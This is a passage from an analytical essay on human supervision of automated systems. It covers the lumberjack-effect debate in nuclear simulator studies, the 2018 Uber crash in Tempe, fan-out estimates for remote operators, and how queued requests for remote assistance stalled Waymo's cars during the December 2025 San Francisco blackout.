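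When a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. The operator may well need a control centre for this, but the centre's staff are not the only safeguard against a driving error causing a crash.

Article 14 and the British Act could coexist, because Article 14 mostly regulates design and the Act mostly assigns responsibility. But European legislators expect good design to make supervisors effective, whereas British legislators have decided not to rely on anyone being constantly ready to take over the driving.

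### Supervisors or partners?

Some researchers blame the same failures on the attempt to divide work between people and machines. Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2004 that automation should be a "team player". Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and others later developed Coactive Design, a method based on the idea that people and machines depend on each other throughout a task. Giving the machine more work changes what each needs from the other, as with Norman's silent autopilot.

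Designers using the method break a job into small parts. For each part, they ask who can do it, who else could help, and what information or control the helper would need. The person and the machine should each be able to observe, predict and direct what the other does.

| | What the person needs from the machine | What the machine needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | A display of what it is doing and how close it is to its limits | Signs that the person is present and alert |
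| **Predictable** | Behaviour the person can plan around | Actions that fit the agreed procedure |
| **Directable** | A way to change its plan or stop it | A response to warnings such as "pull up" |

Shneiderman wants machines to be "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable", which is almost the same as the middle column. These words leave out the right-hand column, although some of his favourite devices belong there. For example, a breathalyser wired to the ignition monitors the driver and blocks the command to start the car if the driver has been drinking. The two sides would probably also agree that Flight 447's cockpit needed a stall warning that keeps sounding as the stall deepens, and controls that let each pilot feel what the other is doing.

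The dispute is over whether a machine can be a partner. Shneiderman says it can't, because partners share responsibility and computers cannot carry any. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, think an AI system can be both a tool and a collaborative teammate, but they insist that a human make the final decision. The two positions are closer than their wording suggests, because a teammate that can always be overruled and never held responsible is not much of a partner in Shneiderman's sense.

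Whether designers think of the machine as a partner or a tool still affects what they build. Those who want a partner will want it to report trouble that nobody programmed it to recognise, as the first officer does in Norman's thought experiment, while those who want a tool will provide good displays and interlocks and rely on people to notice trouble. Xu and colleagues point out that AI systems may cope with situations their designers did not fully anticipate, which would make the first approach more practical. They also warn that such systems can behave unexpectedly, and both sides require that a machine not surprise its crew.

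Some practical evidence supports the interdependence approach. Johnson's team used it in a robotics contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and came second in the 2015 final. But the teams differed in more than their design method, and a contest cannot show whether someone would still be paying attention after three uneventful years.

### The control-centre reply

Defenders of control centres can accept almost everything in this history and blame the failures on badly designed supervision. Half of Bainbridge's paper is about remedies, which gives them plenty of support. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that isn't feasible. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, so some operators evidently want the practice. She also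 recommends alarms that monitor other alarms, automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a growing fault, and automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap.

Staffing and authority also affect how well people supervise machines. A team can rotate its members before their attention fades and give them other work between alarms. Operators also need to know that nobody will punish them for stopping a machine that turns out to be fine, because a stop button is not much use in an organisation that treats every stop as a loss. According to Elish, managers at Three Mile Island had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

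This is a good reply for a power station, where people can practise on a simulator and the company can afford one, but it is weaker for a driverless fleet. Staff who only answer queries from the cars have no manual driving to practise, and a company that automated to save on labour has to spend more on its supervisors as they have less to do. Simulators also can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge would train people in general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to drill operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

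The reply also needs to be open to disproof. If its defenders blame every failure on bad design, no accident could count against supervision. Requiring evidence beforehand, as Green does, could make the reply testable. A regulator could run surprise faults in a simulator, measure what share the staff catch in time, and credit the control centre with only that share. The tests would have to stay in the simulator, because Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a working system if somebody makes it fail on purpose.

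## Do supervisors stay aware enough to step in?

For decades, researchers have used simulators to test how people respond to unexpected faults, though mostly with students doing simple tasks. The results bear on the first question that divides the three positions, which is how well a supervisor responds when a machine fails after months of working well. Sceptics expect the supervisor to notice late and take over badly, and to do worse the more the machine had been doing. Defenders of control centres expect trained staff with good displays to cope however much the machine does, and would blame a poor result on the displays, the training or the staffing. Advocates of assured autonomy tend to agree with the sceptics, but their case doesn't depend on the sceptics being right, because they want a machine that reaches its fallback state whether or not anyone is watching.

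### The lumberjack effect

The sceptics predict that automation that does more of a job will give better results while it works and worse ones when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall". In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that guides surgeons during an operation. If the effect holds, a more automated version will make surgeons faster and more accurate when it is right, but its errors will do more damage.

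The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation of the same task. Automation counted as higher-degree if it did more at one of the four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or extended to a later stage.

Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers used rank correlations, which they averaged across the experiments. An experiment's correlation was −1 if performance after a failure got significantly worse with each increase in automation, +1 if it got significantly better with each increase, and 0 if no two conditions differed significantly.

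| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the evidence is much stronger for the benefit in normal running than for the other three. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two experiments workload rose sharply. Situation awareness fell in five experiments and rose in two, and four found no effect. The averages also show only the direction of each effect, so a correlation of −0.34 could mean that people took control a second later or that they missed the failure altogether.

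The researchers' most useful finding for designers comes from six experiments comparing automation that only analyses the situation with automation that also chooses the action. Across this boundary, the correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68, and that with performance after a failure dropped to −0.90. Their explanation is that choosing actions keeps a person's understanding of the situation up to date. If so, a metro controller who decides when to release a stopped train is better placed to step in than someone watching driverless cars that make all their own decisions.

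The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to come from only two experiments, both run by members of the same research team, since the other four have no results for taking over after a failure. Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students and only three used experts, so it is a good summary of how novices behave in a laboratory but a much less certain guide to how people behave in a control room.

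### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who also ran the transparency experiments with nuclear crews, tested the lumberjack effect on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). They reanalysed a 2002 experiment in which eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Each crew followed procedures by hand in one condition and used a computerised system that automated the procedures to a different degree in each of the other three.

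The scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, in which the crew or the automation opened and closed 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew was supposed to notice the problem and close a separate block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then activated the relief system, and a later automatic reactor shutdown activated it again. Each time, the crew needed to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant losing coolant. The researchers varied which valve stuck and what caused the disturbance.

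| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Time to respond | None found |
| Task performance | None found |
| Workload | None found |
| Situation awareness, from a questionnaire after the scenario | Improved |
| Operators' own ratings of working with the automation and staying in the loop | Got worse |

In the awareness questionnaire, operators rated how important eight readings, such as pressures and levels, had been to what happened. The researchers scored these ratings against those of experts on the plant. Operators scored better with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores.

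Other simulator studies gave Jamieson and Skraaning similar results. Their paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes a French experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The result is hard to interpret because the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they didn't have to use the automation. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with operators supporting it when systems failed. The researchers searched the data and found 17 probable cases of operators falling out of the loop. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

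Researchers tried to grade the automation in six realistic scenarios by measuring how often, and for how long, controllers, interlocks and other automatic devices had been active. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on how they combined the measurements. If nobody can agree which of two real control rooms is more automated, it is hard to apply the lumberjack effect there or to argue that it doesn't exist.

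### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the nuclear experiment could not support such a broad rejection. Mica Endsley later agreed with most of their objections and added some of her own.

The most obvious problem is that with only eight crews, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They put the power of the larger analysis at 94%, which is high. But power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, and a smaller effect could still matter when a reactor is losing coolant.

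The objection to the awareness questionnaire is stronger. An operator may know that the position of a relief valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Operators also answered after the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that experienced operators keep a running memory of events, that no measure of awareness has been properly validated for this kind of work, and that freezing the simulator would have interrupted the work. These are reasonable defences of the questionnaire, but it still didn't record what the crew knew when the valve stuck, so it is poor evidence that automation improved awareness. The lack of an effect on performance is more important.

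The operators reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think the researchers gave these reports too little weight. The psychologist Shayne Loft argues that experts may correctly sense that they would struggle if the job got harder. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators may instead have been unused to the automation or disliked it. Both explanations fit the evidence, because nobody tested the crews with a harder failure.

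Endsley's point about surprise seems to me the most damaging to the experiment as a test of supervision. A crew that has already dealt with one stuck valve will probably expect trouble in the next scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that crews still varied widely in whether they thought to close the block valve and how soon they did it, so the task had not become trivial. But a crew can be watching for a problem and still find it difficult. The operators were also busy carrying out or following a procedure, which is very different from sitting through a long run of uneventful night shifts.

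Endsley also argues that more automation does the most harm when other tasks compete for attention, and that this experiment had no competing tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning call the second claim plainly wrong, because their operators were handling several plant problems at once. They are right about the workload, but all of those problems concerned the same plant. Working on one could therefore help an operator notice another, whereas answering email does not help a supervisor notice a problem.

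The two sides also disagree about what would count against the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, so a few good experiments that fail to find it are a serious problem for it. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes people more likely to lose track, though they may cope on a given day. She cites 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, and classes 58% of them as cases of people being out of the loop or losing situation awareness. These cases show that professionals do lose track in real work, but not how often, because the list leaves out the flights on which the crew noticed a fault and dealt with it.

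In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to assume that a student's lab performance predicts a reactor operator's performance. It also makes it harder to apply their own results to driverless cars, because a reactor crew and a remote fleet supervisor have very different jobs.

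Onnasch and her colleagues have shown that the trade-off is common in simple laboratory tasks, but Jamieson and Skraaning found that it is not inevitable, at least for trained crews who are actively working and whose automation stops when something is wrong. Neither group has shown what happens to a professional who has watched a reliable machine for months.

### What counts as a failure

Wickens and colleagues also started a separate argument by objecting that the nuclear experiment had not made the automation under study fail. The researchers varied the degree of automation in the procedure system, which kept working as designed, but the fault was in the relief system. A proper test, they argued, would have made the procedure system disappear or give wrong instructions. More automation in one system might well help a crew manage a fault in another.

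Endsley disagreed with them here, because real automation often runs into problems when another part of the system fails. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) makes the same case with three aviation events, and criticises researchers' definitions as either too narrow or so broad that almost any misunderstanding qualifies. Skraaning and Jamieson separate cases in which the automation itself breaks, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic failures, in which the automation may do what its designers intended but with bad data or in conditions they had not planned for. Hidden modes and other problems in how the automation interacts with its operator form a separate category.

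The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and Waymo's entry into closed freeway lanes both included systemic failures. A faulty sensor reading led the 737 MAX's software to push the nose down, while the Waymo car could be in the wrong place without anything being broken. Such failures are hard for a supervisor to notice because the machine can keep operating with no error message and nothing obviously missing from the screen.

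Experiments rarely include systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used them. In many studies the automation just hands back control, which alerts the driver that something has happened. The nuclear experiment was more realistic in this respect than most of the research it challenged, but its automation stopped when the valve stuck, which gave the crew a clue. Wickens and colleagues are therefore right that it didn't test what happens when automation misleads people while showing no sign of doubt. However, their narrow definition of failure would exclude many of the most important accidents.

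### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video of the operator. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), except for the planned swerve and the alert, which come from a newsletter account, *Blind Spot*.

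| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a bicyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to swerve round what it has classed as a stationary obstacle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a crash is imminent and beyond what its braking is set up to avoid | Still looking down |
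| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alerts the operator that the car is slowing down | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The operator had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes on its second lap of a test route. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, and the camera showed her repeatedly looking away from the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It ruled out fatigue, drugs and inexperience on her part.

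Uber had removed other protections. Its system would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and left that to the operator. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled their system's emergency manoeuvres because these behaved erratically. Constant false braking is also dangerous, but the presence of a supervisor helped to justify a less safe machine, which relied on a person looking up at the right moment instead of a brake that works every time it is triggered.

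Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, while companies such as Cruise still used two. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. Uber rarely checked the camera recordings to see whether its operators were paying attention. After the crash, it restored the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and made the Volvo's own safety systems available again. It told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

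The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, but charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's moral crumple zone describes this outcome well, although the operator is a less sympathetic example than the pilots of Flight 447 because she chose to watch television.

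Defenders of control centres can fairly say that this was supervision at its worst, because she worked alone at a repetitive task, with no useful alert and nobody checking on her. Sceptics reply that companies trying to save money will often arrange supervision that way. We can't tell from the crash whether more automation made her less attentive, because we have no less automated car to compare. But it does show that a distracted supervisor can fail to step in even when she has enough time, a clear view and her hands near the controls. Someone in a remote centre would have no better view and could be supervising other cars as well.

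Research on ordinary drivers also suggests that situation awareness depends a lot on what else people are doing. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who turn to other tasks while the automation is on are less aware of the situation than when they drive manually. Turning to other tasks is easier in cars that steer themselves as well as controlling their speed. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the findings on drivers' workload and their glances away from the road as mixed.

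### A vest that buzzes

Touch can alert a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England supervised a simulated driverless car or drone. After about ten seconds, a sound signalled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in. A buzz on the back showed the direction of each vehicle, and for drones a buzz on the chest or abdomen showed whether it was above or below.

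Participants did this with the camera screens alone, with the vest alone, and with both. They reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and then rated their situation awareness and workload.

| | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
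| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Both arrangements with the vest significantly raised overall awareness scores without significantly changing workload. This is encouraging for a supervisor who already has a lot to watch. It's also slightly odd that people who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people watching four camera views.

The scoring explains much of this. Participants used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which gives a higher score when a situation feels less demanding. In the drone trials, switching from screens to the vest raised the average score by about 5.5 points, and about 3.3 of those came from lower ratings of demand. Ratings of understanding did not rise significantly with the vest alone. A few buzzes may feel easier to follow than a sky crowded with drones, but the supervisor may also have learned less about the drones.

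Participants' reports of the hazards could have shown whether they really knew more, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings. Participants also never had to intervene. To save someone in Tempe, the operator would have had to notice the danger without an audible alert, work out what was happening, choose to brake or steer, and do so in time. Feeling well informed is only part of this, and a person can feel well informed and be wrong. The nuclear crews, conversely, felt less in control with more automation, but their measured performance didn't suffer.

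Objective tests of awareness are better evidence, though researchers disagree about how much better. Endsley cites two studies in which people who scored higher on awareness took over faster after a problem with the automation. Bakdash and colleagues, who pooled 678 results from 77 papers, questioned how well awareness scores track performance. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) argues against using that work to dismiss the whole concept, and says critics have chosen their evidence selectively. The safest course for a designer is to measure whether supervisors stop the right machine in time, because that matters much more than their questionnaire scores.

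### An experiment that could settle it

The dispute has lasted partly because each side's experiments lack features that the other side's have. A decisive experiment would have professional supervisors work full shifts in a realistic control room for weeks or months, with automation that almost never fails, and then make the automation fail once without warning.

Staging only one failure per crew is important because a crew that has seen one will be looking for another. Loft notes that people often miss the first failure and get better at catching later ones, yet most studies stage several in one session. Each crew can therefore provide only one result unaffected by expecting a failure, and the researchers have to compare different crews instead of testing the same crew under every condition.

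That means the experiment would need many crews. Suppose crews catch 90% of failures when they choose the actions themselves and 70% when the machine chooses. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 62 crews in each group, or 124 in all, whereas the nuclear experiment had eight. Detecting smaller differences would take far more crews, and so would comparing different kinds of failure, which the argument over definitions suggests is necessary. At least some crews should face automation that carries on normally with bad data.

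Both groups would need equally good displays, training and staffing, so that a badly designed control room could not explain the result. The main measure would be whether the crew prevented the harm. Researchers should not freeze the simulator to ask questions beforehand, since that might alert the crew. They could record where people were looking and interview them afterwards.

If crews whose machines chose the actions caught far fewer failures, that would be the evidence for the lumberjack effect that its critics rightly demanded. If the two groups did equally well, defenders of control centres could claim that good design overcomes the effect. The share of failures caught would matter as much as the difference between the groups. If crews caught 95% with less automation and 90% with more, the sceptics would be right about the trade-off, but most people would still want crews in the control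 room.

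## How many machines can one control centre supervise?

Each nuclear crew in those experiments supervised one plant. Companies with driverless fleets want each supervisor to look after dozens of vehicles, since a supervisor for every car would cost about as much as a driver. How many machines one person can supervise depends on how often they need help, how long each problem takes, and how many need help at once. The standard formula leaves out the last factor.

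### The fan-out estimate

*Fan-out* is robotics researchers' term for the number of machines one person can run effectively. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

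fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of an operator's attention. During those ten minutes, the operator can help five other robots for two minutes each before the first one needs help again. The operator can therefore supervise 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots, where the added 1 is the robot currently getting attention.

An operator supervising six of these robots is busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Within that limit, the operator could supervise about four robots.

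The two times also affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for much longer, but the instructions could take so long to write that the operator could control fewer robots. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, which raises the fan-out without improving anything else.

Neglect time depends partly on the operator, because someone who distrusts a robot will check on it before it needs help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. In a test with human operators, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The overestimate grew as operators' beliefs about how long a robot could run by itself became less accurate.

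### What the formula leaves out

Cummings and Mitchell were interested in military drones, which can be lost while they wait for an operator. They identify three kinds of waiting. A drone may wait in a queue behind another drone's problem, or wait while the operator thinks and types a command, or wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They count the second kind as interaction time and add the other two to the formula:

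fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the delivery robots wait an average of two minutes for the operator, the estimate drops from 6 to 10/4 + 1 = 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their revised formula on a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones, where the operator only had to deal with exceptions, the cut was 36%. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, so the true capacity could be lower.

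Switching between machines takes time as well. The operator has to work out where the next robot is, what it was doing and what went wrong. A designer who measures interaction time with one operator and one robot will miss this switching time. If reorientation takes 30 seconds, the delivery operator can supervise five robots instead of six. The loss is larger where the help is quick, because 10 seconds of reorientation doubles the time a 10-second answer takes.

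Better displays can make both noticing and reorienting easier. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the buildings their simulated fleet was inspecting. They froze the simulation to test the pilots' situation awareness, and found that pilots maintained it with 5 to 10 drones. With more, up to 15, the pilots stopped following the fleet and reacted to alerts. Six pilots are too few to fix the limit precisely, but the change in how they worked suggests that a person with a large fleet no longer knows what the fleet is doing and depends on each machine to report its own problems.

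All these estimates use averages, so they work best when the machines fail independently. A fleet of identical cars in one city often doesn't.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

On 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, though some vehicles will always be parked or charging.

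The agents answer questions from the cars but do not watch them. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to any free agent with the right training. The agent might say whether a street is closed or suggest a path round an obstacle, and then returns to the pool. The car's software decides whether to use the advice. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before the answer arrives.

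This arrangement removes the delay that Cummings and Mitchell found to be the largest, because nobody has to notice which car needs help. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it will not send a request, and no agent will be watching to notice the error.

Senator Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) draws on their replies and the follow-up questions. Four of the replies describe rather different arrangements.

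| Company | What remote staff can do | If help is slow or unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths, which the car may reject | The car keeps making its own decisions and can pull over |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and give guidance when a car asks | The company adds staff, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of cars available |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
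| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it | A second centre in Palo Alto backs up the one in Austin |

Remote driving occupies one person completely while it lasts, so a company that relied on it often would need many more staff. Tesla lets staff start driving a car remotely only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and then limits them to 10 mph. This lets them move a car out of an awkward position without sending someone to fetch it. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

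Aurora (2026) gives the clearest account of how to keep safety from depending on remote assistance. The company requires that a truck's safety should not suffer if no remote agent answers, for whatever reason. If a company meets this requirement, the number of vehicles per agent affects how many trips finish on time and how many vehicles end up at the roadside, but has little effect on how many people get hurt.

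The ability to reject a remote agent's advice gives a car only limited protection, because the car requests help when its software is uncertain and may therefore be unable to detect a wrong answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus while the bus's stop sign was out.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles request help, and the ratio of cars to agents gives only a rough idea. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) argues that 70 people could not look after 3,000 cars unless the cars handled the vast majority of situations by themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that people are secretly driving the cars. But if each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can give 8,400 answers an hour, or nearly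 three per car. The ratio would therefore also allow for cars that need advice about every 20 minutes, which are still some way from needing no supervisor.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 agents support 3,000 cars, each car requests help about once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents would be busy and 45 free. If the requests were independent, more than 40 agents would be busy only about 0.2% of the time. A manager with years of figures like these might reasonably conclude that 70 agents were too many.

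### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They could do this without help, but sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

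This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and their requests for confirmation arrived in a spike that left the agents behind. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), cars idled while they waited for answers. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve round them.

City officials counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, as Jacobs reported at the time in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, so many cars must have stalled more than once. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, instead gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 dark signals the cars got through, although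 ordinary gridlock may have caused some of the stops.

One of the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. One of those fires was the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Firefighters can normally telephone Waymo and ask a remote agent to move a car, but the surge that stranded the cars also overwhelmed the hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Calls to the city's own emergency number rose by 40%, GSMinfo says, and the mayor eventually reached one of Waymo's chief executives by text to demand that the company stop its service.

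Waymo paused the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. People had to retrieve about 60 cars by hand, and first responders moved two of them. The service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

In January, Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a hearing before a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on 2 March, its representatives apologised and accepted responsibility for the poor communication, but declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. One of them, Chinmay Jain, said that Waymo forecasts demand in detail and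 can increase the supply of remote assistance to match it, though it evidently could not do so quickly enough in December.

Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It gave no figure for extra staff. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing.

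### How the queue holds the cars

The earlier example can be extended to a blackout, again with illustrative numbers because Waymo has not published the real ones. Suppose that 800 cars in one city each ask for help again 3 minutes after receiving an answer, that each answer still takes 30 seconds, and that all 70 agents handle only these requests.

The agents can answer 140 questions a minute. If no car had to wait, each would ask a question every 3.5 minutes, and the agents would receive about 229 a minute. A queue therefore builds up until so many cars are waiting that the rest ask only 140 questions a minute.

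At that point each car gets an answer every 800/140 = 5.7 minutes. It spends 3 of those minutes driving and half a minute with an agent, so it waits about 2.2 minutes. At any moment about 420 cars are moving and 380 are held, 310 of them in the queue.

Fan-out gives the same result. Each agent can run 3/0.5 + 1 = 7 cars here, so 70 agents can run 490, and the other 310 wait in the queue. On an ordinary day, the same formula gives about 121 cars per agent. The number drops because the neglect time has fallen from an hour to three minutes for every car in the city at once, even though the agents and cars perform as well as before.

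Real traffic is less orderly than this, and some real delays were much longer than two minutes. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If an agent clears the car at the back of a jam, that car still can't move and will soon request help again. Agents have to free the cars in the right order, but a system that handles each car separately can't arrange that. Smith suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Olsen and Goodrich had described a simple version of the problem, in which robots that all start in one corner get in each other's way however good their operator is.

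A fallback state that engineers have tested on single vehicles may not be safe for a fleet. Stopping is usually safe when one car meets a situation it cannot handle, but hundreds of cars stopping in traffic during an emergency are a hazard.

### More staff or fewer questions

Missy Cummings, who wrote the drone paper with Mitchell and later advised the US road safety regulator, thinks more people are needed. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she says remote staff are there for times when the system does not respond as it should, and that the federal government should require backup staff for catastrophic failures.

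Waymo instead relied mainly on a software update that tells its cars when there is a power cut, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively and send fewer requests. The table applies these and other remedies to the illustrative blackout, ignoring the small queues that chance would add.

| Change | Agents busy | Cars held at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 of 70 | 380 |
| 35 more agents | 105 of 105 | 170 |
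| 70 more agents | 114 of 140 | 114 |
| Answers take 15 seconds instead of 30 | 62 of 70 | 62 |
| Half the cars park off the road | 57 of 70 | 57 |
| Cars ask after 10 minutes instead of 3 | 38 of 70 | 38 |

Reducing the number of questions works best here, and it costs nothing on days when the lights are working. Extra staff are expensive, and keeping agents below the 70% limit would take 163 of them for this one city, while the whole fleet of 3,000 needs only 36 by the same standard on an ordinary day. The rest would be idle nearly all the time, a job Bainbridge thought people could not do well. A company could keep trained people on call instead, but they might take an hour to log in, and an earthquake could affect them too if they lived nearby.

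Advocates of assured autonomy can therefore cite the blackout as evidence for their position, because the confirmation check, a human safeguard, held up an ambulance. In the earlier break-even formula, this counts as harm caused by supervision.

Waymo has fixed the problem by giving its cars more freedom in a situation where it once thought they needed human confirmation. The company says the 7,000 crossings during the blackout passed without incident. By the arithmetic Kalra and Paddock used for miles, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the cars have fewer than about one incident per 2,300 crossings. Human agents had also approved some of those crossings. The change is probably sensible, given Waymo's crash record in ordinary city traffic, but the blackout is weak evidence for it.

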